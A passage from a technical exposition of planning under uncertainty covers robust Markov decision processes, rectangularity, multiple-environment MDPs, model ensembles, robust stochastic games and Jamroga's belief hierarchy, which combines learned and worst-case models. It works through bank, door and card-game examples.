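| 3 | 12.32 | 12.65 | 10.83 |
| No limit | 12.47 | 13.67 | 12.07 |

The agent makes the risky offer when one or two rounds are left and the normal offer when three or more are left. With no limit on the number of rounds, it can count on at least 13.67 from a customer, compared with 20.5 when it knew that the probability of return after a normal offer was 0.8.

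The inner minimum is easy to compute even when an action has many possible outcomes, provided each probability has its own interval. In the procedure Suilen and colleagues describe, the program gives every next state its lowest possible probability, then assigns the rest to the worst states first, up to their upper limits. Suppose three next states are worth 0, 10 and 20, with intervals of 0.1–0.5, 0.2–0.6 and 0.2–0.7. The lower limits add up to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to assign. The worst state gets 0.4 of this and the middle one gets 0.1. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the action's worst-case value is 7.

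### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation finds a separate worst case for every state and action. This is correct only if the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the rest. Researchers call an uncertainty set with this property (*s*, *a*)-rectangular. In an *s*-rectangular set, the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on one another, but different states are still independent. In a non-rectangular set, the probabilities for different states may also depend on one another.

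Researchers often describe the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The agent picks an action, and nature then picks the most harmful distribution the set allows. With an (*s*, *a*)-rectangular set, nature's earlier choices do not restrict its later ones.

This makes planning easier because the agent has nothing to gain from learning. In the bank example, the model with all three return probabilities at their lower limits is the worst for every offer. An agent that prepares for this model doesn't need to find out whether it is true. If the set is also convex, the best strategy depends only on the current state and does not randomise. Suilen and colleagues also report a result by Iyengar that if the agent's and nature's choices depend only on the current state, it makes no difference whether nature has to repeat its choice when the agent returns to a state.

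With an *s*-rectangular set, the agent may have to randomise. Without rectangularity, it may also have to remember the whole history, and even calculating the worst-case value of a given strategy is NP-hard. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) proves that non-rectangular problems are hard by translating logical formulas into them, so that a fast planner could also decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

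Even with rectangular uncertainty sets, some problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities. For (*s*, *a*)-rectangular sets, an algorithm can evaluate a strategy in polynomial time, and it can find the best one in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor is part of the input, deciding whether some strategy reaches a given value is in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also solve parity games in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is a long-standing open question. For *s*-rectangular sets, the best bound in the paper is PSPACE.

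Rectangularity also prevents the change of mind in the urn example, where the agent planned to guess red but preferred black once it learned that the ball was not yellow. In a rectangular version, nature chooses the probability of yellow and then, separately, the share of black among the other balls. It can combine "no yellow balls" with "no red balls", so the plan to guess red is worth 0 from the start. The agent now prefers black both before and after the news, but it is preparing for an urn with 120 black balls although it knows that there are exactly 40.

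The same thing can happen in more practical problems. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross two bridges. A west wind makes it fail on the first bridge with probability 0.3, an east wind does the same on the second bridge, and the wind stays the same all day. The robot therefore succeeds with probability 0.7 in either wind. A rectangular model allows the wind to change between the bridges, so the guaranteed probability of success falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

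Researchers have looked for assumptions between the two extremes. With *k*-rectangularity, the probabilities may differ from their expected values in at most *k* places. With *r*-rectangularity, the probabilities depend on a few underlying factors, and only the factors have to be independent. In the robot's case, the wind would be one such factor.

### Two doors and a fixed environment

In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Raskin and Sankur proposed a model made up of a finite list of Markov decision processes, called environments, with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of them is the true environment, which is fixed from the start. The agent always sees the current state but is not told which environment it is in. Raskin and Sankur give the example of a medical treatment that may depend on how the patient responds and has to work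 for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart in advance.

Suppose one of two doors is safe. The agent can run three independent tests, each of which points to the safe door with probability 0.9, and then open the door that most tests point to. All three tests are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The agent therefore finds the safe door with probability 0.972, whichever door it is.

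No other strategy has a better guarantee. A strategy cannot guarantee more than it achieves on average over the two environments, and if both doors are equally likely to be safe, the best possible average is 0.972. Bordais and Raskin (2026) prove more generally, in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, that for a broad class of goals the best guarantee equals the value a Bayesian agent could reach under the least favourable prior.

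With another prior, the Bayesian strategy can have a worse guarantee. If the agent gives the left door a 95% probability of being safe, it opens the right door only when all three tests point there. It expects to succeed with probability 0.986, but if the right door is the safe one, it succeeds with probability only 0.729.

An agent that uses worst-case reasoning has to stick to the plan it made before the tests. Suppose two tests point left and one points right. Both environments are still possible, so an agent that recalculates the worst case at this point will ignore the tests and toss a coin. It can avoid this by starting from the least favourable prior, which is one half for each door, and updating it. The three results raise the probability of the left door to 90%, so the agent opens that door, as it had planned.

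All of this depends on the environment staying fixed. If nature can swap the doors after the last test, the tests are worthless. The guarantees are then much lower:

| When nature chooses the safe door | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Before the first test, with no later changes | 0.972 |
| After the last test, but before the agent's random draw | 0.5 |
| After it sees which door the agent opens | 0 |

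The last two rows correspond to the two kinds of rectangularity. In every model of the *s*-rectangular set, exactly one door is safe, but which door is safe cannot be linked to the earlier tests. The agent can still toss a coin to choose a door. An (*s*, *a*)-rectangular set also cannot link the two doors to each other, so it includes a model in which both are dangerous.

Suilen and colleagues point out that papers on *s*-rectangular sets often leave implicit whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing, although this affects the result. In one of their examples, the agent can expect a reward of 75 if nature doesn't see the action first and 55 if it does.

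Raskin and Sankur describe the assumption of independent choices as a simplification that gives only pessimistic guarantees, because it ignores what the agent learns along the way. The criticism is fair when the unknown fact is fixed, such as the position of a wall. It is less convincing for the malicious bank customer who behaves normally for 30 rounds and then starts to cheat, because an agent that had used those rounds to rule out cheating would be wrong. A modeller can include "normal for 30 rounds, then always cheats" as a separate environment, but only if they anticipate that behaviour.

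### Finding one strategy for every environment

If the agent can test the doors as often as it likes, it can get its chance of success as close to 1 as it wants. With five tests and a majority vote, the chance is 0.991. It never reaches 1, because most of the tests could still give the wrong answer. Researchers say the agent can win limit-surely (with probability as close to 1 as it wants) but not almost-surely (with probability exactly 1).

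Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, explain the difference with a deck of cards. Someone has removed one card from a deck of 52, and the agent has to name it. The agent may look at the top card as often as it likes, and the deck is shuffled each time. With probability 1, it will eventually see all 51 remaining cards and know which one is missing. If someone has added a duplicate card, the agent can only guess the card that has come up most often. By looking more times, it can make the probability of error as small as it likes, but not zero.

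Raskin and Sankur also give a number of observations that is always enough. Suppose an event has probability *d*₁ in one environment and *d*₂ in the other. To identify the environment with an error of at most ε, the agent needs about

2 · ln(1/ε) / (*d*₂ − *d*₁)²

observations. For the doors, *d*₁ = 0.1 and *d*₂ = 0.9, so the formula gives 15 tests for an error of 1%, although five are in fact enough. If each test were right only 55% of the time, it would give about 920.

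Sometimes the agent can win without identifying the environment. Suppose the vault's code is a fixed binary digit and wrong entries have no consequences. An agent that picks a digit at random each time will open the vault with probability 1, even if it has no memory. Raskin and Sankur's algorithm for two environments uses the same idea. It first excludes any action that could make the goal unreachable in one of the environments. If each environment still has a strategy that reaches the goal with probability 1, the agent can switch between the two strategies at random until one succeeds.

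The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a suitable strategy exists. The results cover parity objectives, a general class that includes reaching a goal, avoiding a danger and returning to some state again and again.

| Required probability in every environment | Fixed number of environments | Any number |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| As close to 1 as desired | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
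| A given lower value, approximately | NP-hard even for two | PSPACE or EXPSPACE |

Raskin and Sankur proved the polynomial results for two environments. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) showed that deciding whether a goal can be reached with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete when the number of environments is not fixed. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) extended this to a wider class of goals. Chatterjee and colleagues settled the case of probabilities close to 1.

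For lower probabilities, the best earlier algorithm needed doubly exponential memory. Bordais and Raskin reduced this to exponential memory (EXPSPACE). The requirement falls to polynomial memory if the probabilities in the input are written in unary, so that a denominator of 1,000 takes a thousand symbols instead of four.

The problem is still easier than planning with hidden states in general. For partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the hidden part of the state can keep changing, deciding whether an agent can reach a goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete. Whether it can get arbitrarily close to 1 is undecidable. In a multiple-environment process, an environment the agent has ruled out stays ruled out, so the set of candidates can only shrink. The algorithm of van der Vegt and colleagues uses this by solving the problem for the smaller sets first and reusing its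 memory as it moves from one set to the next.

A winning strategy can be very large. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct a family of problems with 2*n* environments in which every winning strategy needs at least 2ⁿ memory states. In the first half of each problem, the agent sees *n* clues that each rule out one environment from a pair. In the second half, it has *n* guesses for the *n* environments that remain, so it has to remember every clue. With 20 environments, the agent needs at least 1,024 memory states. For an agent without memory, deciding whether a winning strategy exists is NP-complete.

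They also built a program on top of the model checker Storm and compared it with two existing methods for problems with hidden states, allowing 30 minutes and 32 gigabytes for each run. Their program was faster in almost all cases than the more similar of the two methods. The other method can find strategies but cannot show that none exists.

### Ensembles of learned models

These methods require someone to list the environments in advance. An agent that learns from data can produce its own list by training an ensemble of several models, usually neural networks, on the same observations. The agent treats the models' predictions about an action as reliable if they are similar, and treats the action as poorly understood if they differ.

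A planner that relies on a single learned model tends to exploit the model's mistakes. It searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, which can be high because the plan is good or because the model is wrong. The Oxford thesis *Planning with learned ignorance-aware models*, by Filos, calls this overoptimisation. Overoptimisation is most dangerous in situations unlike the training data, where no data has corrected the model's errors.

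According to the survey *World Models* (2026), PETS trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a probability distribution over next states, then simulates candidate plans with different members of the ensemble. *REAL Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, 2022) takes a more cautious approach, treating planning as a game in which an opponent picks the member that is worst for the agent. In Foffano's experiments, the resulting strategies did better than ones that assumed the learned model was correct.

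The alternative is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. A method called MOPO, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, replaces the predicted reward *r*(*s*, *a*) with

*r*(*s*, *a*) − λ · *u*(*s*, *a*),

where *u* measures uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOPO was designed for offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of data and cannot try anything out. MOReL, another offline method, uses a threshold. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, if the members' predictions for an action differ by more than the threshold, the simulation moves to a halt state with a large negative reward.

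Suppose three models predict the bank's average payoff from a new group of customers, and *u* is the difference between the highest and lowest prediction.

| Offer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Penalised average, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 14 | 11 | −4 | 7 | −4 | 2.5 |
| Normal | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

An agent that averages the predictions makes the risky offer, while one that uses the worst prediction makes the normal offer. An agent that uses the penalty makes the normal offer with λ = 0.25, but the risky offer if λ is below about 0.18. MOPO instead measures uncertainty as the largest spread that any single member predicts for the outcome, so its uncertainty can be high even when the members agree with one another.

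Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much to value caution, much like choosing ε in the weighted rule. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the penalty needs careful tuning and may discourage useful exploration once the agent starts acting in the real environment. Its method, HiP3, computes a range of strategies from optimistic to pessimistic and chooses among them according to the current state. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 models and maintains a probability for each. The agent then plans with a smaller group drawn from the pool.

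An agent that plans for the worst member of the set also has to decide how long that member applies. If the opponent can switch members at every step, the agent prepares for sequences of events that no single member predicts, such as the wind turning between the bridges. If one member applies for the whole plan, the ensemble is a multiple-environment process, with the same computational difficulties.

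Better predictions don't always lead to better plans. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) tested this with a simulated robot in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The training data for every model came from the same 200 episodes, about 57,000 transitions in all. The planner was also the same each time, comparing 50 candidate ten-step action sequences.

| Model | Prediction error | Average reward | Collision rate |
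|---|---|---|---|
| Single learned network | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |

The ensemble's prediction error was almost 40 percent lower, but the robot collided more than twice as often. The difference in reward was statistically significant (*p* = 0.005). The result comes from one simulated task and a very small ensemble, so it does not show that ensembles generally make planning worse. But it is a reason to test the plans themselves, since a model with a low average error can still be wrong on the few predictions that determine whether the robot collides.

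A more basic problem is that all members of an ensemble can make the same mistake. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses ensembles to find strategies for games from recorded play, states the underlying assumption that the models' predictions should differ where the data are uninformative and be similar where the data are sufficient. Nothing guarantees this, because the members learn from the same data and often have the same design.

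Suppose the bank has only ever made risky offers to long-standing customers. Three models trained on its records predict payoffs of 10.8, 11 and 11.2 from a risky offer to a new customer. These predictions differ by at most 0.4, so with λ = 0.25 the penalty is 0.1. The bank makes the risky offer whether it averages the predictions, plans for the lowest one or subtracts the penalty. If new customers actually accept 40% of the time and cheat 40% of the time, the bank loses 27.9 a round. Training more models on the same records would probably not help, because the records include no risky offers to new customers.

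### Games with uncertain probabilities

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent's only opponent is nature. A concurrent stochastic game also has other players. It resembles a concurrent game structure, except that the players' joint choice gives each possible next state a probability instead of determining a single next state. A program can use this model to check statements such as "the drone reaches its target with probability at least 95%, whatever the other aircraft do".

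He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extend this to games in which the transition probabilities are known only within intervals. Earlier robust methods for several agents mostly required the players to take turns, ignored exact probabilities, or learned from samples without giving a verified guarantee. In a game between two opponents, the agent's robust value is

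max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of min over *P* of E[*X*],

where σ₁ is the agent's strategy, σ₂ is the opponent's, *P* is any transition function within the intervals, and *X* is the agent's payoff.

Suppose the robber can reach the vault through either of two corridors, and the guard can watch only one. They choose at the same moment. The robber gets through a watched corridor with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and through an unwatched one with probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Always using the same corridor guarantees the robber only a 0.1 chance of getting through. Tossing a coin to choose raises the guarantee to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, which is the robust value. An ATL analysis would show only that the robber has no plan that is certain to work.

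He and Parker solve these games by adding nature as a player on the opponent's side. Since nature and the opponent share the same goal, the result is an ordinary two-player game, which existing algorithms can handle. They implemented this as an extension of the model checker PRISM-games. For games between two opponents, they report that it performs about as well as checking the same games with exact probabilities.

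The guarantee has several limits. The method assumes (*s*, *a*)-rectangular uncertainty, so it can be too cautious in the ways described above. The intervals must also exclude zero unless the transition is known to be impossible, so they can represent doubt about how likely an event is, but not about whether it can happen. If the intervals are estimated from data, some may be wrong. With 100 independent intervals that are each correct with probability 95%, the chance that all are correct is only about 0.6%, so a guarantee for the whole game needs much wider intervals.

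When the players are not direct opponents, He and Parker look for a robust Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player could gain by deviating alone, whichever transition function is right. If there are several, they choose the one with the highest total payoff in the worst case.

A robust equilibrium may not exist, even if the game has an ordinary equilibrium for every possible transition function. Suppose two robots can each take a northern or a southern route and never get in each other's way. Each route is passable with a probability somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Whichever route a robot takes, in some model it would have done better on the other one, and the same is true if it chooses at random. The game therefore has no robust equilibrium, which would require that no player have regret in any model. The robots still have maxmin strategies, since either route gives each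 of them at least a 0.5 chance of getting through.

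## Combining a learned model with a worst-case model

A robust planner prepares for the worst model in its set, even when it has good evidence for another one. Jamroga's agent also keeps a worst-case model, but gives it less weight as its trust in the learned model grows. The idea began with Jamroga's *Multilevel Modeling of Dialogue Environment for e-Commerce Agents* (2001), about software agents that sell things online. Such an agent may have to choose whether to use text, speech or pictures with a customer it barely knows. Both sides want to communicate, so the agent has little reason to treat every customer as an enemy, but some customers will try to cheat. Jamroga proposed that the agent use more general knowledge whenever its specific knowledge of a customer is insufficient or inaccurate.

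### The belief hierarchy

In his thesis, Jamroga arranges the agent's models from specific to general. User profiles are the most specific, and each describes how one customer has behaved so far. Stereotypes, such as "honest customer" and "dishonest customer", are more general. The most general models are default assumptions, which the agent uses when it can't trust anything it has learned. These can include a worst-case model.

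The models form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links in which no route leads back to its starting point. Each link goes from a model to a more general one, and a model can link to several others. For example, the profile of a customer with a mixed record may link to both stereotypes.

Each model *M* in the hierarchy has a confidence value *C*(*M*) for how far the agent trusts it to be accurate. Each link has a membership value μ for the degree to which the subject of the lower model is a case of the higher one. The profiles also have membership values, because the agent may not be sure which customer it is dealing with. If a new customer logs in with a password that nobody else could have, her profile has a membership value of 1, but the agent's confidence in the profile is close to 0. If the agent has an excellent profile of an old customer but suspects that someone else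 is using his account, the confidence is high and the membership value is low.

Jamroga also outlines a version without numbers, in which each level is a set of logical statements. The agent tries to prove an answer at the most specific level and moves up a level if it can't. It therefore answers each question from only one level, whereas an agent with numerical models can use several at once.

### The evaluation formula

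Write eval(*M*, *a*) for the value of action *a* according to model *M* alone, for instance its expected payoff. The agent combines this with the more general models:

E(*M*, *a*) = *C*(*M*) · eval(*M*, *a*) + (1 − *C*(*M*)) · Σ μ(*M*, *M*′) · E(*M*′, *a*).

The sum covers the models *M*′ one level above *M*, and μ(*M*, *M*′) is the membership value of the link between them. A share *C*(*M*) of the score comes from the model itself. The rest comes from the models above it, which divide their share in the same way. The final score of the action is

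E(*a*) = Σ μ(*M*) · E(*M*, *a*),

where the sum covers the most specific models. The agent then chooses the action with the highest score.

Jamroga sets three conditions:

- All confidence and membership values lie between 0 and 1.
- The membership values of the links leading up from a model add up to 1, and so do the membership values of the most specific models.
- Every default model has a confidence of 1.

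Under these conditions, the weights of all the models add up to 1. A default model passes no weight on, so the weights in its score add up to 1. A model one level down keeps a share *C* and splits all of the remaining 1 − *C* among its links, so its total is *C* + (1 − *C*) = 1. The same argument applies to each lower level.

The second condition assumes that the categories are complete and do not overlap. The third means only that the agent has no more general model to fall back on, not that the default models are certainly true. If a default model leaves out a harmful response, such as a customer using the safe offer to empty another account, no choice of confidence values will correct the error.

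In the thesis's simplest numerical example, each of three levels has one model. The agent has confidence 0.7 in its profile of the current customer and 0.45 in its model of the average customer. The profile gets weight 0.7, the average-customer model gets 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135, and the default model gets 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165.

To apply these weights to the bank game, suppose the average customer accepts 50% of the time, cheats 20% of the time and otherwise skips the offer.

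| Model | Weight | Risky | Normal | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current customer (70/10/20) | 0.7 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| Average customer (50/20/30) | 0.135 | −4.85 | −0.85 | 0.40 |
| Always cheats | 0.165 | −100 | −30 | 0 |
| Combined score | 1 | −9.38 | −2.19 | 0.37 |

The agent makes the safe offer because the default model predicts such large losses, even though that model has less than a sixth of the total weight.

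A larger example has two profiles, two stereotypes and two default models (a random agent and an enemy). The agent gives customer 1 a membership value of 0.9 and customer 2 a value of 0.1.

| Model | Confidence | Links to more general models | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 0.8 | honest 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Customer 2 | 0.4 | honest 0.7, dishonest 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Honest customer | 0.9 | random agent 1.0 | 0.1998 |
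| Dishonest customer | 0.6 | random agent 0.5, enemy 0.5 | 0.0108 |
| Random agent | 1 | none | 0.0258 |
| Enemy | 1 | none | 0.0036 |

The only route to the enemy model goes through customer 2 and the dishonest stereotype, so its weight is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0036. The thesis misprints the last two weights as 0.0582 and 0.036, which would bring the total to 1.0648.

This hierarchy gives the agent very little protection. If the agent lost all confidence in both profiles, the weight of the enemy model would rise only to 0.006, while the honest stereotype would get about 0.87. An agent that doubts its profile of customer 1 therefore mostly assumes the customer is honest. Lower confidence makes an agent more cautious only if the links lead to a cautious model.

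### Two models in the bank game

For his experiments, Jamroga uses the smallest possible hierarchy, with one profile and the default assumption that the customer always cheats. The score of an offer is then

eval(*a*) = *C* · eval_profile(*a*) + (1 − *C*) · eval_default(*a*),

which has the same form as the weighted Hodges-Lehmann rule. One simple measure of confidence is *C* = *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of answers the agent has observed. To see the effect of confidence alone, suppose that the profile stays at 70/10/20 throughout.

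| Observations | Confidence | Risky | Normal | Safe | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −100 | −30 | 0 | safe |
| 8 | 0.889 | −1.24 | 0.31 | 0.40 | safe |
| 9 | 0.900 | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.41 | normal |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | normal or risky |
| 11 | 0.917 | 1.84 | 1.26 | 0.41 | risky |
| 100 | 0.990 | 10.00 | 3.76 | 0.45 | risky |

The scores of the risky, normal and safe offers, multiplied by *n* + 1, are 11.1*n* − 100, 4.1*n* − 30 and 0.45*n*. The normal offer beats the safe one when 3.65*n* is greater than 30, which first happens at *n* = 9. The risky offer beats the normal one when 7*n* is greater than 70, which first happens at *n* = 11.

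The agent thus goes from the safest offer to the riskiest within three observations. The normal offer is best only at confidence values between about 0.892 and 0.909. Over most of the scale, changing the confidence doesn't change the agent's offer in this game. At a confidence of 0.7, the agent makes the safe offer even if the profile predicts that the customer will always accept. The risky offer would then score 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 100 = −9, the normal offer −2 and the safe offer 0.35.

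The rule also doesn't limit how much the agent can lose. By the time the agent makes its first risky offer, it has earned only about 12 on average, and it then loses 100 if it is cheated once. The worst case is one term in a weighted average, and its weight shrinks as observations accumulate. The rule makes the agent more cautious, but an agent that must keep its losses below some amount needs an explicit limit on them.

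The benefit of adding the worst-case model can be small. In the first section's example, a malicious customer starts to cheat after 30 normal rounds. An agent that relies on counts alone then loses 400 or 330 before it switches to the safe offer. An agent that combines the same counts with the worst-case model switches one round earlier and loses 300 or 230.

### Would a single model be enough?

In this example, the two-model rule does exactly the same as adding one imaginary cheat to the counts. If *c* of the *n* answers were cheats, the profile puts the probability of cheating at *c*/*n*. Combining it with constant cheating gives

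(*n*/(*n* + 1)) · (*c*/*n*) + 1/(*n* + 1) = (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

This is the share of cheats among the real answers and the imaginary one combined. Jamroga concedes that ordinary Bayesian updating of a single model would arguably be enough in his simplest experiments, and the calculation supports this.

His main answer is that customers do change. Suppose the agent notices something odd after 30 observations and wants to give constant cheating half the weight. With two models, it lowers its confidence to 0.5 and makes safe offers. If all seems well the next day, it can raise its confidence to 0.95, and the risky offer again scores about 5.5. With a single set of counts, it would have to add 30 imaginary cheats, which would still make up 5% of the data after another 540 real observations. The agent could delete them instead, but keeping track of which observations are imaginary amounts to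 keeping two models.

A Bayesian could instead use a richer single model, in which an honest customer may turn into a cheat with a small probability in each round. The agent's suspicion would then rise and fall with the evidence, without a separate confidence value. This works better if the designer knows what kinds of change to expect and roughly how likely they are. A confidence value requires less knowledge. The agent only has to notice that its profile no longer predicts well, because the worst-case model covers whatever the customer is doing instead.

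Jamroga also answers that the models may differ too much in structure to merge. The agent can still average each action's values across the models, but only if those values measure the same thing. For example, it can't meaningfully average the payoff from one round with the total payoff from a customer over several years.

If both models change with experience, the agent has to store them separately anyway to update them. This takes relatively little computation. The amount grows only in proportion to the number of models, and a program can update them in parallel because they share only the incoming data.

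### Combining strategies instead of evaluations

The agent can also work out the best strategy under each model and then mix the strategies. With two models, the result is

*S* = *C* · *s*_profile + (1 − *C*) · *s*_default.

If both of these strategies are pure, the agent follows the profile's recommendation with probability *C* and otherwise plays the safe strategy. Jamroga extends this to the whole hierarchy with the same weights as before and proves that the result is always a proper mixed strategy.

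The two methods can lead to very different behaviour. In the bank game with a confidence of 0.9, an agent that combines evaluations makes the normal offer. An agent that combines strategies makes the risky offer 90% of the time and the safe offer 10%. It never makes the normal offer, because that offer is not the best one under either model. At a confidence of 0.5, which *n*/(*n* + 1) reaches after a single observation, this agent makes the risky offer half the time and loses an average of 50 a round against a cheat. The mixture depends only on which offer is best under each model, so it does not account for a cheat costing 100 on a risky offer and 30 on a normal one. Jamroga found that combining strategies did not work well in this game.

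Mixing is more useful when the safest strategy is random. In the three-by-three game from Jamroga's 2003 paper, for example, the maxmin strategy plays a1, a2 and a3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose a profile predicts b1, b2 and b3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The best response is a1, with an expected payoff of 1.2. At a confidence of 0.5, the combined strategy plays the three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its expected payoff is 0.6 if the profile is right and −0.5 in the worst case, compared with 1.2 and −1 for a1 alone.

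An agent that combines evaluations can also protect itself in this game if it includes the maxmin strategy among its options. It then plays the maxmin strategy when its confidence is below about 0.45 and a1 when it is higher. An opponent who can predict the switch to a1 will always answer with b1. Combining strategies is therefore a reasonable choice against an opponent who may anticipate the agent's moves, especially if no single action is safe. Combining evaluations is better when the possible losses differ greatly in size and one of the actions is safe.

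Later researchers have proved guarantees for similar mixtures. *Near-Optimal Consistency-Robustness Trade-Offs for Learning-Augmented Online Knapsack Problems* (2024) is about filling a limited space with items that arrive one at a time. Its algorithm, MIX, combines a method that relies on a prediction with one designed for the worst case. The total profit is λ times the first method's profit plus (1 − λ) times the second's, where λ sets how much to trust the prediction. Suppose the first method earns 80% of the best possible profit when the prediction is right and nothing when it is wrong, while the second always earns at least 20%. With λ = 0.5, the mixture earns at least 50% when the prediction is right and at least 10% when it is wrong. The paper also proves that no algorithm using a prediction of a single number can achieve a much better trade-off.

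This guarantee holds because neither method can lose money. But in the bank game, the risky half of a mixture can lose 100 a round, and the safe half earns far too little to offset that loss.

When actions are quantities, such as the force a motor applies, an agent can average the actions themselves instead of choosing between them at random. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021) averages the actions of two controllers, one that trusts a forecast fully and one that ignores it. The paper proves a bound on how much the combined controller's cost can exceed the best possible cost, and this bound depends on the trust parameter. The offers in the bank game are separate options, so they can't be averaged.

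### ATL models in the hierarchy

ATL fits naturally at the top of a belief hierarchy because it allows for the worst response from the other agents. In *What Agents Can Probably Enforce*, Bulling and Jamroga consider this worst-case assumption appropriate for life-critical systems, security protocols and expensive ventures such as space missions. In the hierarchy, an ATL model can supply a plan's worst-case value, while a learned model adds probabilities for the other agents' choices.

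Jamroga works through two examples of this kind in the thesis. He offers them to illustrate how the method could help and does not claim that it improves performance.

The first is another version of the rocket puzzle, with two types of cargo. Agent *x* loads, unloads and flies the rocket, and *z* refuels it. Agent *y* can only help or do nothing. The light cargo earns *x* and *z* 1 unit when it reaches Paris, and *x* can load and unload it alone. The heavy cargo earns them 5, but *y* has to help *x* both load and unload it.

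Model checking shows that *x* and *z* have an infallible plan for delivering the light cargo if the heavy cargo isn't already in the rocket, but they have none for delivering the heavy cargo. The most harmful *y* helps to load the heavy cargo and then refuses to help unload it. The rocket then stays full forever, so the team can't deliver any light cargo either.

Suppose the team's profile of *y* gives a probability of 0.5 that *y* helps with loading and 0.6 that *y* helps with unloading. If the team tries to deliver the heavy cargo, there are three possible outcomes:

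| What *y* does | Probability | Team's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| helps both times | 0.3 | 5 |
| helps to load but not to unload | 0.2 | 0 |
| refuses to help with loading, so the team takes light cargo | 0.5 | 1 |

Trying the heavy cargo has an expected payoff of 2 and a worst case of 0. With a confidence of 0.7 in the profile, this plan scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. Delivering the light cargo scores 1 under both models, so the team should try the heavy cargo whenever its confidence in the profile is above 0.5, as it is here.

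Jamroga assumes that *y* follows a fixed policy and that the probabilities express the team's uncertainty about that policy, so if *y* refuses to unload once, it will always refuse. If *y* made a new choice each time, *x* could keep trying, and *y* would eventually help with probability 1. With a fixed policy, the team can't safely learn by experiment, because by the time it discovers that *y* won't unload, the rocket is already stuck.

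The logic in *What Agents Can Probably Enforce* can express part of this calculation. Its formulas can express that a group can achieve a goal with at least a given probability, assuming a particular prediction of how the others will behave. Assuming the profile of *y*, for example, the team can deliver the heavy cargo with a probability of at least 0.3. The team still has to decide how far to trust that prediction.

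The second example is the end of a bridge game, with 16 cards left. The players can see each other's cards. The declarer, who plays two of the four hands, needs three of the last four tricks. She scores 130 if she takes three, −200 if she takes two and −500 if she takes one. Opening with a spade guarantees −200, the best result she can force.

She can also open with the ace of hearts. The best reply for her opponent East is to throw away the ace of spades, which gives the declarer −500. Most players would throw away a low club by reflex, and the declarer would then score 130. If she thinks East will make this mistake with probability 0.9, her expected score is 0.9 × 130 − 0.1 × 500 = 67. At a confidence of 0.8, the combined score is 0.8 × 67 − 0.2 × 500 = −46.4, well above −200. (The thesis once gives the confidence as 0.85, which leads to the same choice.) The risky opening is better at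 any confidence above about 0.53.

In the rocket example, the learned model helps because *y* may be friendly. In the bridge example, East is certainly an opponent, but a learned model can still help by predicting East's mistakes. Jamroga based the bridge example on a deal from a high-level tournament, in which many players missed a completely safe winning plan because of the same reflex.

If the players can't see each other's cards, the declarer has a strategy that would earn −200, but she can't identify it and doesn't even know it exists. The most she can guarantee is −500, which is also the worst possible result in this example, so every strategy has the same worst case. The worst-case model then adds the same amount to every plan's score, and which plan is best depends only on the learned model, however little the declarer trusts it.

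The worst case also depends on which moves the modeller includes. Jamroga sketches a version of the game in which a player can swap a card for one hidden in a sleeve, and marks the resulting states as illegal. The declarer can then look for the best result she can guarantee without cheating, and a profile of her opponents can include the probability that they cheat.

The profiles would be hard to obtain in practice, because games like these have dozens or hundreds of states and the agent needs a prediction of the other players' behaviour in each one. Jamroga suggests simplifying the game or borrowing predictions from similar players and situations, but he leaves both ideas to future research.

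## Measuring how far to trust a learned model

The weights in a belief hierarchy protect an agent only if its confidence in a learned model is low when that model is wrong. Jamroga writes that a learned model may be unreliable because the agent has too little data or because the world has changed since the agent collected it. Most learning algorithms account for neither problem. For example, they use a customer's profile the same way after two answers as after two hundred.

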